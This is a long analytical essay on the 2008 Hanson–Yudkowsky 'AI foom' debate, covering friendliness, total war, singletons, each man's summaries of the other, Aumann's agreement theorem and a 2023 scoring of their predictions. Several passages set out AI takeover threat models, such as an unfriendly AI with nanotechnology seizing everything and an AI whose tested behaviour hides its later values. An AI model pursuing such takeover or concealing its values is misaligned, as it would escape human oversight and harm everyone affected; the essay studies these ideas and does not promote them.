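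The correction to "friendly" did not last either. On 29 November Hanson wrote of making new beings into "friendly" slaves with no inclination or ability to fight, and he complained in the comments that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". On 5 December, in *Friendly Projects vs. Products* (pages 329 to 332), he distinguished "project friendliness", which concerned how the winners of a race would treat the losers, from "product friendliness", which concerned whether the new creatures would cooperate with their creators or rebel. Hanson said he had been unsure which was the main concern. Yudkowsky chose the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". Yudkowsky had said much the same almost three weeks earlier, so Hanson had apparently corrected his sentence then without taking in the definition.

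Even "product friendliness" was not quite what Yudkowsky meant, because an AI could obey its creators faithfully and still cause a disaster if they had given it the wrong goals. He thought that leaving out or distorting a single value could turn a utopia into a dystopia.

Once they were discussing the same problem, they disagreed about how hard it was. Hanson expected failures to come mainly from poor judgment, with people overestimating their control over their creatures. He argued that if every project took the danger seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down enough to keep track of what was happening. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's behaviour in tests does not show what it will do in the very different circumstances that follow. He added that its values had to survive a billion successive changes to its own design, and that nobody had the mathematics to guarantee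 this. Hanson asked why watching an AI develop through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its later values, and the ebook includes no answer under that post.

### How Hanson defined total war

Hanson first complained about talk of war during the discussion of ems. Shulman had described a team that kept its lead secret and used its ems to make better ones. Hanson replied that groups build war chests because they expect a war, and that wars often follow when people plan for them. Shulman answered that the hope of profit would be enough of a motive, since a firm that improved its ems before selling the technology would own something much more valuable.

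James Miller then predicted in *Billion Dollar Bots* (22 November) that governments would spend trillions racing to build ems. He argued that the American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and make the technology safe, but each would gain by rushing, whatever the other did. Hanson replied that Miller, like Yudkowsky and Shulman, was assuming that people would think they were in a total war. Miller suggested that Hanson consider the mathematician John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

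Hanson gave his full reply in *Total Tech Wars* (29 November, pages 196 to 203). He opened with a story of Yudkowsky's in which one country develops working research ems a day before its rivals. They run at ten thousand times human speed, so they can do more than a year's thinking in an hour. They use the hour to make themselves ten times faster, and the next hour gives them more than eleven years. The country could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a better trick. (Yudkowsky had added that he did not really believe in this scenario, which Hanson left out.)

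Hanson describes total war as a state of mind. People believe that the other side will accept nothing but total victory, that they themselves cannot surrender, and that anything one side gains the other loses. They then refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent or luxury, and put everything into winning. They don't have to start shooting, because the best strategy may be to grow quietly and strike only at the end. Hanson also says that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", which makes it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

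This made Hanson worry about how people discuss new technologies. Every invention benefits some people more than others, so people can describe any invention as a race, and any race as a total war. Ems were the largest technological disruption he could foresee, but he saw no link between ems and war except the size of the prize. Most conflicts in our society take place within a system of peace and property, where winners seldom use their gains to hurt anyone. He asked people not to talk about a technology in ways that others could reasonably take as strong evidence of warlike intentions. He also pointed to a "vast graveyard" of government projects that had wasted money trying to win some technological race.

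Hanson did allow that someone with enough reason to think powerful rivals saw the technology as a total war might have to treat it as one too.

### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky objected that he would never have used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war". He called such scenarios "winner take all", a term he used to describe the technology itself. In the comments on Hanson's post, he described three possible landscapes.

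| Landscape | If participants keep their technology to themselves | If participants share it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | One participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates | The leader controls only a small fraction of progress and cannot dominate |
| Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One participant can take over | One participant can still take over, after one more discovery or by leaving the agreement to share |

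Yudkowsky thought that the landscape was probably somewhat steep for nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI. He argued that a prophecy can be self-fulfilling only in a somewhat steep landscape, because that is the only kind where the result depends on whether people share.

The table is the clearest statement either man made of how expectations and technology fit together, but Yudkowsky was talking about the prophecy that one participant will dominate, and Hanson about the prophecy that there will be a war. In a smooth landscape, a country that wrongly expects its rival to take over may attack first, and people would die in the war even though nobody could have taken everything. Fear could also start a war in a landscape with cliffs, if other countries attacked the leading project before it reached the top. Hanson's worry therefore applies to all three landscapes.

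Yudkowsky used an example to explain why he expected some AIs to take over if they could. In it, an unfriendly AI has nanotechnology and nobody else does. Sharing the technology and trading would bring the AI 10 utilons (units of whatever it values), and taking over the universe would bring it 1,000. Yudkowsky expected it to take over, and asked whether Hanson agreed or thought this was true "but forbidden to speak". Hanson replied that he was not forbidding anybody to say anything, and that if "unfriendly" meant that an AI saw itself in a total war, then of course it would fight instead of trading.

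The example assumes that the takeover is certain to succeed. If a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. If it would lose 1,000 by failing, it needs a chance above 50.5%. Yudkowsky was right about what an AI with such goals would do once its position was secure. But Hanson doubted that a single AI would get into that position, and the payoffs are irrelevant to whether it would.

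Hanson did not accept "winner take all" as a replacement for "total war." He replied that if everything is at stake, the two are the same, and it makes little difference to the losers whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. He allowed that an argument from the technology landscape might work, but he had not seen one yet. He thought Yudkowsky would need a very good argument to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than anything before it.

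### Having the option to rule

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK* (30 November 2008, pp. 204–215 of the ebook). He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making entity at the highest level. It could be a superintelligence with technology that nobody else has, or a federal world government with its own army. Yudkowsky also imagined a galactic operating system that an 80% majority of the population could control.

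Yudkowsky insisted that having the option to rule is different from using it. He thought technology would determine whether anyone had that option, and that the outcome would then depend on who had it. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would take everything, including the atoms in human bodies, unless a binding treaty stopped it. But he thought other possible minds would decline to rule, or would rule without starving anyone or running people's lives.

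Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that if many agents can attack one another, they will spend vast resources on defence and race to grab whatever nobody owns. Hanson had written about such a race among interstellar colonists. Yudkowsky also wanted some way to stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a private star system. He thought any good future needed global rules of this kind, even without a singleton. The later summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK* covers only this part of Yudkowsky's post and leaves out the quarrel about war that prompted it.

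Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what sort, but he was wary of the total war it might take to create one. He also pointed out that if "winner-take-all" now meant that somebody ends up with the option to rule, they needed another term for the features of a technology that lead to this. He had suggested comparing technologies by how unequal they make the results, which would have put AI on the same scale as familiar inventions.

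"Singleton" also caused some confusion. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, Shulman pointed out that Bostrom's examples include a widely shared moral code with some means of spreading and defending itself. Another reader answered that under such a broad definition we already live in a singleton, and nobody would object to keeping it. A third reader was terrified of any government with absolute power and cited Lord Acton on power corrupting. Yudkowsky replied that Acton's warning was about humans and that a Friendly AI would not have this weakness, though he admitted that trusting the people who set it up was harder.

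### The line of retreat

Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson could not consider a winner-take-all future calmly because Hanson saw it only as a disaster. He asked whether Hanson had a "line of retreat", meaning a plan for what he would do if his doubts turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky said that if minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over, he would try to get emulated people to set up a shared constitution under majority control.

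Yudkowsky asked Hanson about a large, local jump in capability. Hanson replied that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself to win, or failing that, for those who most shared his values. To Hanson such a jump already meant war, so he answered a different question from the one Yudkowsky had asked. Yudkowsky compared this to a religious believer who, asked how he would live if there were no God, promises to ignore the void in his heart. He thought Hanson would start looking for ways to avoid a war if he really came to expect such a jump. One example he gave, without necessarily recommending it, was regulation that slowed AI down while people enhanced themselves.

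Hanson then gave a better answer, saying that on Yudkowsky's assumptions he "might well join" Yudkowsky's coalition. The same day, in *Stuck In Throat*, he had accepted that if nobody can prevent all other attempts at a superhuman AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to build a friendly one first. So if Yudkowsky was right about the technology, their practical conclusions were close.

They talked past each other in a similar way on 15 December, when Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson described a dozen people around a magic ring that would make its owner invincible. He said that if they could not reach a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would grab it first, provided he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Yudkowsky answered that he had asked what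 Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Hanson said he would think very carefully and ask for advice.

### Socialists, supermarkets and ants

Hanson admitted to "mild horror" at anything that encouraged total war, and was surprised that others did not seem to share it. Shulman replied that they did, but that discussing the danger accurately also had benefits.

Yudkowsky, also in the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, compared Hanson to a libertarian who overhears some socialists and accuses them of wanting babies to starve. The socialists are baffled, because only the libertarian has mentioned babies. He may be right that their policies would lead to famine, but he should realise that they do not believe this. Similarly, Yudkowsky had spoken of large, local jumps in capability, and Hanson had brought up total war. Yudkowsky deliberately gave Hanson's part to the more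 sympathetic character. He wanted the two of them to examine the assumption that led from such jumps to total war before going further.

Hanson said that if someone tells the world that he is building an AI and plans for it to take over, "that sounds to me like a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky replied that a total war ought to involve stabbing at least one person, and he went through Hanson's definition point by point. He admitted that he would not surrender to the world, but he did not think the world was seeking total victory over him, and he cooperated with it every time he shopped at a supermarket. He also had nothing against dissent or luxury.

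Yudkowsky was right by the first part of Hanson's definition, since he did not hold the beliefs it describes. But under the second part, other people's beliefs are enough. If a substantial group heard about his plan and concluded that they were in a total war, then they were, even if Yudkowsky behaved peacefully.

Hanson said he was not very interested in which English words fitted best, and gave another example. A human who steps on an ant may hardly notice, but an ant that understood what was happening might think it was in a total war. He was mainly concerned about a human who announces that he will squash the ant and badly underestimates what it can do in return. If new AIs cannot easily take over the world, he argued, projects that say they plan to have their AI do so could cause serious and harmful conflict.

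### Whether they meant different periods

Miller suggested that the two might not be contradicting each other. In his reading, Hanson claimed that no group would dominate after the first ems appeared, while Yudkowsky claimed that there would be a dominant group, or a high risk of total war, from about a day before an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if a long time passed between the two events. Miller expected a long gap because the first ems would be expensive and slow, perhaps needing ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one.

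Miller had noticed a real difference. Hanson wrote *Total Tech Wars* mostly about ems, and Yudkowsky had granted that the first ems would give nobody a special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed. But even if ems came well before any AI takeover, the two would still disagree about the takeover, because Hanson thought a sudden one by a single AI very unlikely. The time in between might not be peaceful either. In Miller's story, governments start racing as soon as they expect cheap ems, years before ems dominate the economy.

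### Without the word "war"

Hanson and Yudkowsky would still have disagreed about how abruptly AI capability would rise even if they had given up the word "war", as Chalmers would advise. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps, or "cliffs", and Hanson had seen no good argument for them. They also disagreed about how people would react to a project that announced such a plan. Yudkowsky thought he had gone to great lengths to avoid conflict, because he did not want programmers to give an AI their own politics. Under his proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people thought it through, and pursue that. He thought altruistic projects could unite behind this plan much more easily than behind libertarianism or social democracy.

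Hanson granted on 11 December that this might be a superior goal, but wrote that it was still Yudkowsky's goal, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well say that Martin Luther King declared total war on the rest of the United States because he wanted a nonviolent resolution. Yudkowsky was defending the plan as fair, while Hanson was predicting how other people would respond to it, and even a fair plan can frighten people who do not understand it or do not trust the programmers to carry it out.

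Hanson had good reason to worry about careless talk of a takeover, particularly if a takeover is impossible, because people could then fight over a danger that did not exist. But his warning is not evidence about whether the danger exists. Yudkowsky had good reason to want that question answered first. If AI capability can jump suddenly, people who avoid the subject to keep the peace will be unprepared when one project makes such a jump.

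## How each restated the other and explained the disagreement

Hanson and Yudkowsky each tried several times to summarize the other's position. Each also stated his own position and corrected some of the other's summaries, so readers can check how well they understood each other. In the last week of the debate, they gave different explanations of why they still disagreed.

### The ideological Turing test

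In a Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a human. The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) adapted the idea after fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could imitate conservatives but not vice versa. Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014) quotes the procedure Caplan proposed. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in the social sciences. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. To pass, a person must state the opposing view as well as those who hold it do.

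A libertarian contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy soon tried to imitate liberals, and more readers thought the attempt failed than thought it succeeded. *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) attributes this partly to readers knowing in advance that the writer was a libertarian. Caplan had warned, in a passage the blog quotes, that the test is not a perfect criterion, especially for "highly idiosyncratic views".

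Both problems arise here, because Hanson and Yudkowsky signed their summaries, and Hanson could not have found five other people with exactly Yudkowsky's views to hide among. But we can still apply a weaker version of the test by comparing a summary with what the other man said he believed and seeing whether he accepted it. His verdict isn't final, because people sometimes reject an accurate summary when they dislike its tone.

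### Hanson's first summary

On 18 November Hanson twice asked Yudkowsky for his argument. When Yudkowsky didn't give one, Hanson wrote it for him in *AI Go Foom* (pages 51 to 54 of the ebook) and asked whether it was close enough to be worth answering.

In Hanson's version of Yudkowsky's argument, a machine can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts, so machines have an advantage in improving themselves. A mind without fixed limits that concentrates on improving itself can probably do so indefinitely, slowly at first and faster as it gets smarter. A system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If its advantage is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from below human level to being able to take over the world.

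Yudkowsky had said much the same in June about human brains and their fixed design. The argument about catching up is more typical of an economist, and Yudkowsky had not argued that way. If a machine starts with a millionth of the world economy's capacity and doubles every week, while the economy doubles every 15 years, the machine overtakes the economy after about twenty weeks.

Yudkowsky offered his own version of the summary without accepting or rejecting the original, and said twice that he had written it in a hurry. He proposed fitting curves to the history of optimization and then asking what they imply for an AI that puts much of its output into improving itself. He expected either a flat line or a foom, depending on whether the AI was above a certain threshold. He compared the feedback to a wheelbarrow that goes faster the further a labourer has pushed it, so that the distance grows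 like compound interest.

Hanson's summary left out the threshold. He described any machine that keeps improving itself as speeding up and eventually winning, whereas Yudkowsky expected a machine below the threshold to make no progress. Hanson also left out the argument from human evolution, which was Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting large gains. Both points were in Yudkowsky's June post. Without them, Hanson's summary gives no reason to think the machine's advantage would be large.

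Yudkowsky told Hanson that they were looking at the problem from extremely different angles. He thought Hanson expected to know what he would say next but was wrong, and he did not feel he could predict Hanson either.

### Hanson's second summary

On 30 November, Hanson tried again to summarize Yudkowsky's position in *Stuck In Throat* (pages 216 to 218). The next day, Yudkowsky began *Recursive Self-Improvement* by stating his claim directly (pages 235 and 236). He thought a local foom, taking weeks or hours, was likely at some point. The AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. This would probably include nanotechnology, which the AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet. He added that he did not mean an AI that was brilliant but harmless because it had no robot hands.

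The table compares Hanson's summary with this statement and with what Yudkowsky wrote over the following ten days.

| Hanson on Yudkowsky, 30 November | Yudkowsky on his own view | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will probably come within a few decades | He gave no date on 1 December or in his list of positions on 11 December | Unconfirmed |
| It will come from a stupid AI making itself smarter | This is a major possibility, but only one of several | Partial |
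| It will go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week | "Weeks or hours" is likely, but the argument also works with two years | Partial |
| It can take over suddenly and without warning | People cannot count on warning or time to react | Good |
| It is so fast because it can change its basic architecture | This matters, but a large increase in hardware might be enough | Partial |
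| Success will come from mathematical thinking and deep insights | This is how to build a Friendly AI, but by default researchers with shallow insights will build an unfriendly one | Poor |
| Nobody can tell its later goals from its behaviour while it is weak | Tests cannot guarantee that it has the right values | Good |

Hanson understood the danger Yudkowsky described better than how it would arise. He combined two of Yudkowsky's scenarios. In the "major nightmare scenario", programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster, and it improves itself until it understands its own workings. In the scenario Yudkowsky wanted, programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that can change itself without changing its goals. In his summary, Hanson started with the stupid machine from the nightmare scenario but credited its success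 to the deep insights from the other one.

Yudkowsky objected on 2 December that Hanson's summary covered only one of the possibilities in his "bestiary", though a major one. He did not describe the others until the next day, so Hanson could hardly have included them. In one of these, which he thought less likely, researchers smoothly raise an AI to average human ability, but it cannot improve itself.

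They also described Hanson's objection differently. On 1 December Yudkowsky wrote that most critics object to the "fast" part of his claim, but that Hanson had objected to the "local" part. Only a day earlier, Hanson had called the speed the hardest part to believe, because the takeoff would be so much shorter than the lead one team has over another, or the time others need to react. For Hanson, the objections to speed and locality were almost the same. A team with a one-year lead would finish a week-long takeoff long before its nearest rival began, but would be only a tenth of the way through a ten-year takeoff when the rival started.

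### Yudkowsky's summaries of Hanson

Yudkowsky gave his fullest summary of Hanson's view of AI on 3 December (pages 275 to 277), describing an economy of specialised AIs that trade skills. He called this a "collective FOOM", because no single AI could bring it about alone. He wrote that it would be no surprise if he had got Hanson's view all wrong, because Hanson had got his all wrong too.

The ebook contains no reply from Hanson under that post, but he sketched a similar future on 7 December. In this future, many developers with real customers follow common standards, share content and compete for market share. AI as a whole may then grow very quickly, while no project gets far ahead. This sketch matches Yudkowsky's account of trade and shared growth, and Hanson's earlier forecasts match Yudkowsky's account of smooth growth with a shorter doubling time.

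Yudkowsky directed one of his main arguments at the idea that each AI would be a narrow specialist, but Hanson's sketch does not require this. Yudkowsky compared AIs that equal people in one complex job, but cannot learn others, to a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Hanson could accept that comparison and still expect general AIs to share their improvements.

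Yudkowsky was less accurate on 8 December. He wrote that Hanson's future contained "little black boxes" that were much like people but cheaper and more numerous, and weren't even faster. Hanson replied that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster ems, and *Emulations Go Foom* does so. He also said that one of his models made Moore's Law depend on how much practice people had at making computers, whereas Yudkowsky had described it as an outside input.

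Hanson's other correction was that he had predicted the economy would double every week to every month, "not six months". Yudkowsky promised in the comments to change the figure. The ebook has his revised text, which already says every month, so Hanson's correction is puzzling there.

Yudkowsky described Hanson's forecast for AI more accurately than the assumptions behind it. He ignored the faster ems, even though the effect of thinking speed was one of their main points of dispute.

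### The order and format of the argument

Hanson had to guess at Yudkowsky's argument because the two disagreed about how to conduct a debate. Between 18 and 30 November, Hanson asked for the main argument, or said he was waiting for it, at least six times. On 21 November he suggested pausing the debate if Yudkowsky was still presenting his views "tutorial-style".

Yudkowsky answered that their styles had clashed in the same way when they met in Oxford. He preferred to go through the premises in order, settling any disagreement before continuing. He thought Hanson wanted to begin with the disputed conclusion and work back to the premises. He worried that this encourages people to look for reasons to defend what they already believe.

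Hanson compared his approach to listening to a talk, where he doesn't challenge every questionable remark because most make no difference to the speaker's main point. He waits for that point and then challenges only what matters to it. He said he would be very surprised if everything Yudkowsky had written so far turned out to matter.

Yudkowsky wrote a long account of the first replicating molecule to check whether he and Hanson disagreed about the past before they discussed the future. In an exchange on 19 November, Hanson said he couldn't imagine that Yudkowsky expected him to dispute anything important in it. Yudkowsky said he had thought Hanson might disagree with the interpretation or emphasis. Hanson replied that after twenty-one years of marriage he knew better than to pick fights about emphasis when clearer disagreements were available.

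Yudkowsky did not state his claim plainly until 1 December, in a post that lists six earlier ones as background. The claim takes only a paragraph, and readers can understand it without the earlier posts. If Yudkowsky had published that paragraph on 18 November, Hanson would have known what each later post was supposed to support, and would not have had to invent a conclusion. But Yudkowsky had reason to worry about defensiveness, since Hanson's early summaries gave them wrong versions of the claim to argue over before the real one appeared.

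The format made this worse. On 30 November Hanson said that people sometimes need a rapid back and forth to learn what each other's words mean, and that long daily posts can be a particularly bad way to do this. Yudkowsky agreed, but said he was changing his sleeping hours and was out of step with Hanson for a few days. He also asked readers not to assume that Hanson conceded any of Yudkowsky's points he left unanswered, because he didn't want people to win arguments by exhausting each other.

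### Why lasting disagreement needed explaining

Hanson and Yudkowsky found it strange that they still disagreed after a month, because both knew a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann considered people who start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly by Bayes's theorem. He proved that if their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows his, and so on without end.

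For example, somebody rolls a fair die and hides it. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Bob learns only whether it is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6. Each knows what kind of clue the other has. They take turns saying how likely it is that the die shows a 1 or a 4. In fact it shows a 1.

| Turn | Stated probability | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | Nothing, because she would say this with either clue |
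| Bob | 1/2 | The number is not 5 or 6 |
| Ann | 1/3 | It is not 4, because with a high number she would now be certain of a 4 |
| Bob | 1/2 | It is not 3, because with that pair he would now say 0 |
| Ann | 1/2 | They agree |

Neither reveals a clue. They reach agreement because each treats the other's probability, and the other's refusal to change it, as evidence. If Ann thought Bob was bad at arithmetic, she could not draw these conclusions.

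Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was an ideal reasoner of this kind, and they had not exchanged exact probabilities, so the theorem does not show that either was being irrational. They used it as a standard, under which someone who keeps disagreeing with an intelligent, honest person should be able to say why that person's opinion is not better evidence.

On 20 November Yudkowsky described himself and Hanson as people who know that "disagreement is not allowed", so he thought their disagreement probably came from intuitions that are hard to put into words. Ten days later he suggested two general causes of disagreement. People may find a claim too incredible to accept on anybody's authority, or they may doubt that the other person can reason well despite an emotional commitment. He had avoided arguing about trustworthiness because he didn't expect that to produce anything interesting.

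### Evidence and trust

In *The Mechanics of Disagreement* (10 December, pages 390 to 394), Yudkowsky used a coin to explain how distrust complicates matters. Suppose your evidence favours heads by 4 to 1, so you say the chance of heads is 80%. The other person takes this fully into account, adds independent evidence, and answers 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Their own evidence must have favoured tails by 12 to 1. If you trust them, you should now say 25% too.

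But the other person may think you are overconfident and treat your evidence as only 2 to 1. The same answer of 25% then means that their own evidence favours tails by only 6 to 1. If you still think 4 to 1 is correct, multiplying 4/1 by 1/6 gives odds of 4 to 6, or a 40% chance of heads. Yudkowsky gave 57%, which does not follow from his figures. He may have multiplied 4/1 by the other person's final odds of 1/3, which would count your evidence twice.

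The mistake does not affect his main point that two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about how much each of them should be trusted. They could in theory settle this too, but he thought that in practice such arguments trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

Yudkowsky listed three reasons people might give for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly wrong, he has clearly not taken their arguments into account, or he clearly trusts himself too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson added that if you knew your opponent would persist only when one of these conditions clearly held, his persistence would be a reason for you to give way. To justify continuing to disagree, you therefore also need to think that he might persist without a good reason.

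In summarizing each other's arguments, Hanson omitted the threshold and combined two scenarios, while Yudkowsky overlooked the faster ems. Each could fairly complain that the other had missed something, but neither could use such mistakes to show that he alone had understood both sides.

### Two explanations of the dispute

In *Wrapping Up* (7 December, pages 352 to 358), Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" and attributed their disagreement about it to different estimates of how much insights into architecture could achieve. He also said that Yudkowsky's scenario flattered people who wanted to be Einsteins. If Yudkowsky was such an outlier, Hanson asked, what did he know that others did not, and why couldn't he tell them?

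The next day, in *True Sources of Disagreement* (pages 359 to 370), Yudkowsky wrote that people cannot easily see inside each other's heads, so each must look for the sources of his own beliefs. He found Hanson's treatment of minds as boxes that stay closed the hardest thing to accept. In Yudkowsky's forecast, somebody opens the box and makes the brain bigger, faster or better designed. He argued that these changes have different effects from adding more minds. For example, four chimpanzees together have as much brain as one person but cannot do what a person can.

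Yudkowsky also said where he could not believe Hanson. He noted that the first replicator had transformed the world, and so had human intelligence. Yet in Hanson's future, minds differ from ours by far more than ours differ from chimpanzees', and the world "somehow does not shatter a third time".

Yudkowsky doubted that Hanson's stated objection, that his concepts were untested, was the real one. To check, he asked readers to compare two models. Hanson's was the paper on machine intelligence that Yudkowsky had already criticised. In Yudkowsky's, computing speed rises exponentially with the amount of research time, which can be written as *y*. If the researchers run on the computers they design, research time passes faster as the computers improve, so

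d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, and *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

Research time then becomes infinite at the finite date *C*, though Yudkowsky did not expect progress to follow the curve that far. Leaving aside the models' conclusions, he asked which model used assumptions that experience had tested better. He thought Hanson's would at best tie, and might do worse.

Hanson replied that most readers could not judge the matter, but that specialists in economic growth could. Yudkowsky objected that those specialists had experience only with human beings. He proposed asking James Miller, and Hanson suggested his own colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already discussed the matter with Hanson, since he himself would not use an AI researcher he had influenced as a referee for his side. They seemed willing to consult Jones, but the comments in the ebook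 include no verdict from him.

Hanson answered the complaint about closed boxes in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (9 December, pages 381 to 384). He wrote that critics usually accuse economists of leaving out too much human detail, but Yudkowsky was accusing them of assuming too much. Simple economic models often contain identical agents who live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, so an economist usually can't tell whether they are people or AIs. Economists can add details when they matter, for example by allowing AIs to copy themselves, run at different speeds, or buy and sell parts of minds.

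Yudkowsky replied that this still left out how much AIs would gain from larger brains and better designs. Hanson thought the trade in mind parts covered those gains. How easily developers could improve those parts, and how much that would be worth, was "exactly the debate we've been having".

Hanson and Yudkowsky came to the same question from different directions and disagreed about why their answers differed. Hanson thought Yudkowsky had adopted a high estimate without enough evidence. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's methods kept him from considering the most important cause. Both criticisms could be true. An economist can include a large return to brain size in a model, but the model doesn't determine how large that return is, and Yudkowsky had no reliable estimate of it either.

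### Weeks and lottery tickets

The two also disagreed about which of them was making the extraordinary claim. Hanson had written, in italics, that Yudkowsky expected an AI to grow from weak to overwhelming within a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a week seems short only to people, since a processor running at two billion cycles a second can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in that time.

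On 9 December, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (pages 374 to 380), Yudkowsky called such claims "antipredictions". He gave the example of a man in a news story who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning a lottery, because he would either win or not. Telling the man he would lose might sound like a bold prediction, but it would only remind him how few of the possible outcomes were wins. Yudkowsky argued similarly that a takeoff lasting between a week and a century would need between about 10^15 and 10^19 successive operations, which is a narrow range. An AI would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and if it took more than a century, a faster one would overtake it.

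Yudkowsky called this a naive version of the argument, and it has a serious weakness. He compared a week with the whole range from the Planck time, an extremely short unit used in physics, to the age of the universe. If every power of ten in that range were equally likely, most takeoffs shorter than a week would also be shorter than a billionth of a second. Nobody expected that, because people know something about how long it takes to run programs, test ideas and build machines. Nobody had a list of possible takeoffs that could be counted like the combinations in a lottery.

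Hanson was not persuaded. He compared himself to a woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He thought large numbers did not show how easily anyone could find better designs for a mind.

### Hanson's account of Yudkowsky's vision

The same day, in *Two Visions Of Heritage* (pages 385 to 389), Hanson tried to describe the visions behind their positions. He thought the future would inherit a huge stock of innovations accumulated in cells, minds and economies, and that values would keep changing as the stock grew. In the vision he attributed to Yudkowsky, a few geniuses create an AI that reinvents almost everything from scratch, becomes "a God to rule us all", and forever loves whatever they told it to love.

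Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly". He said Hanson had missed one of his central points, that programmers should not put their own values into the AI. Yudkowsky personally hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and finally vanish when nobody needed it. He thought it would be wrong to program even this hope into a Friendly AI, because it was only his own.

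Hanson's account was partly accurate. Yudkowsky did expect that one AI could gain overwhelming power, that its values might then stay fixed forever, and that a mistake in them could ruin the future. He also wrote that a well-designed mind would need relatively little data, although he expected it to learn from its programmers and later from a large pool of electronic data. Hanson's biblical language made these points sound ridiculous, so his summary would have failed Caplan's test even if he had got the values right.

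Yudkowsky then asked which changes in values Hanson would refuse to accept, and what would be good about a future in which almost nobody shared his values. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change, he suggested that ems might be only mildly upset by death if recent copies of them survived, which he did not find terrible. Yudkowsky had asked what was worth preserving, while Hanson was mainly forecasting what would happen.

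### The missing core and the list of positions

On 10 December, in *What Core Argument?* (pages 397 to 401), Hanson reviewed Yudkowsky's case again and wrote that there was "just not much there". Yudkowsky had described asking himself how much of AI comes down to large insights. Hanson quoted passages about the brain's poor design and slow neurons as Yudkowsky's answer, and objected that they did not address the relative importance of architecture and content.

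Yudkowsky replied that the passages had nothing to do with the question, which was just what he had been thinking about that day. Hanson had refuted an answer Yudkowsky had not given. But Yudkowsky had raised the question in a post about the sources of his beliefs, and he still did not answer it.

Yudkowsky also clarified that he did not deny that improvements to a mind would eventually bring diminishing returns. He claimed only that this had not happened up to the human level, and he expected good returns for some way beyond it because human thinking has so many visible flaws. Scientists, he argued, spend most of their time on false leads, silly ideas and other distractions, and he guessed that avoiding this waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he might notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Yudkowsky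 had identified possible gains but had not shown how hard they would be to obtain.

The next day Yudkowsky published *What I Think, If Not Why* (pages 402 to 408), a list of fourteen positions without supporting arguments. He wrote that this went tremendously against his grain, but that they could discuss his reasons only once they were clear about his positions. More than half of the list concerned an AI's values and the care needed to get them right. Hanson had spent three weeks asking for the argument that a single AI could suddenly outgrow the world, but the list only clarified what Yudkowsky believed about that.

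## What AI progress since 2008 says

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on what would prove either of them wrong, but later events can still show that some of their statements were claims about the world, however they were phrased, by counting for or against them. If nothing so far has counted either way, the statement may have been only a way of describing things, or the event it concerns may not have happened yet.

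### The 2023 review

In 2023 the LessWrong writer 1a3orn tried to score the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. 1a3orn used only the ebook of the debate, to avoid cherry-picking especially good or bad predictions from everything the two men ever wrote. The review covers predictions on which strong evidence had arrived in the fifteen years since the debate, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. It gives each point to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

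| Claim, put so that Yudkowsky affirms it | 1a3orn's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before ems | Yudkowsky, though both men were very unsure of the dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
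| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will generalize very well | Yudkowsky probably never claimed this in the debate |

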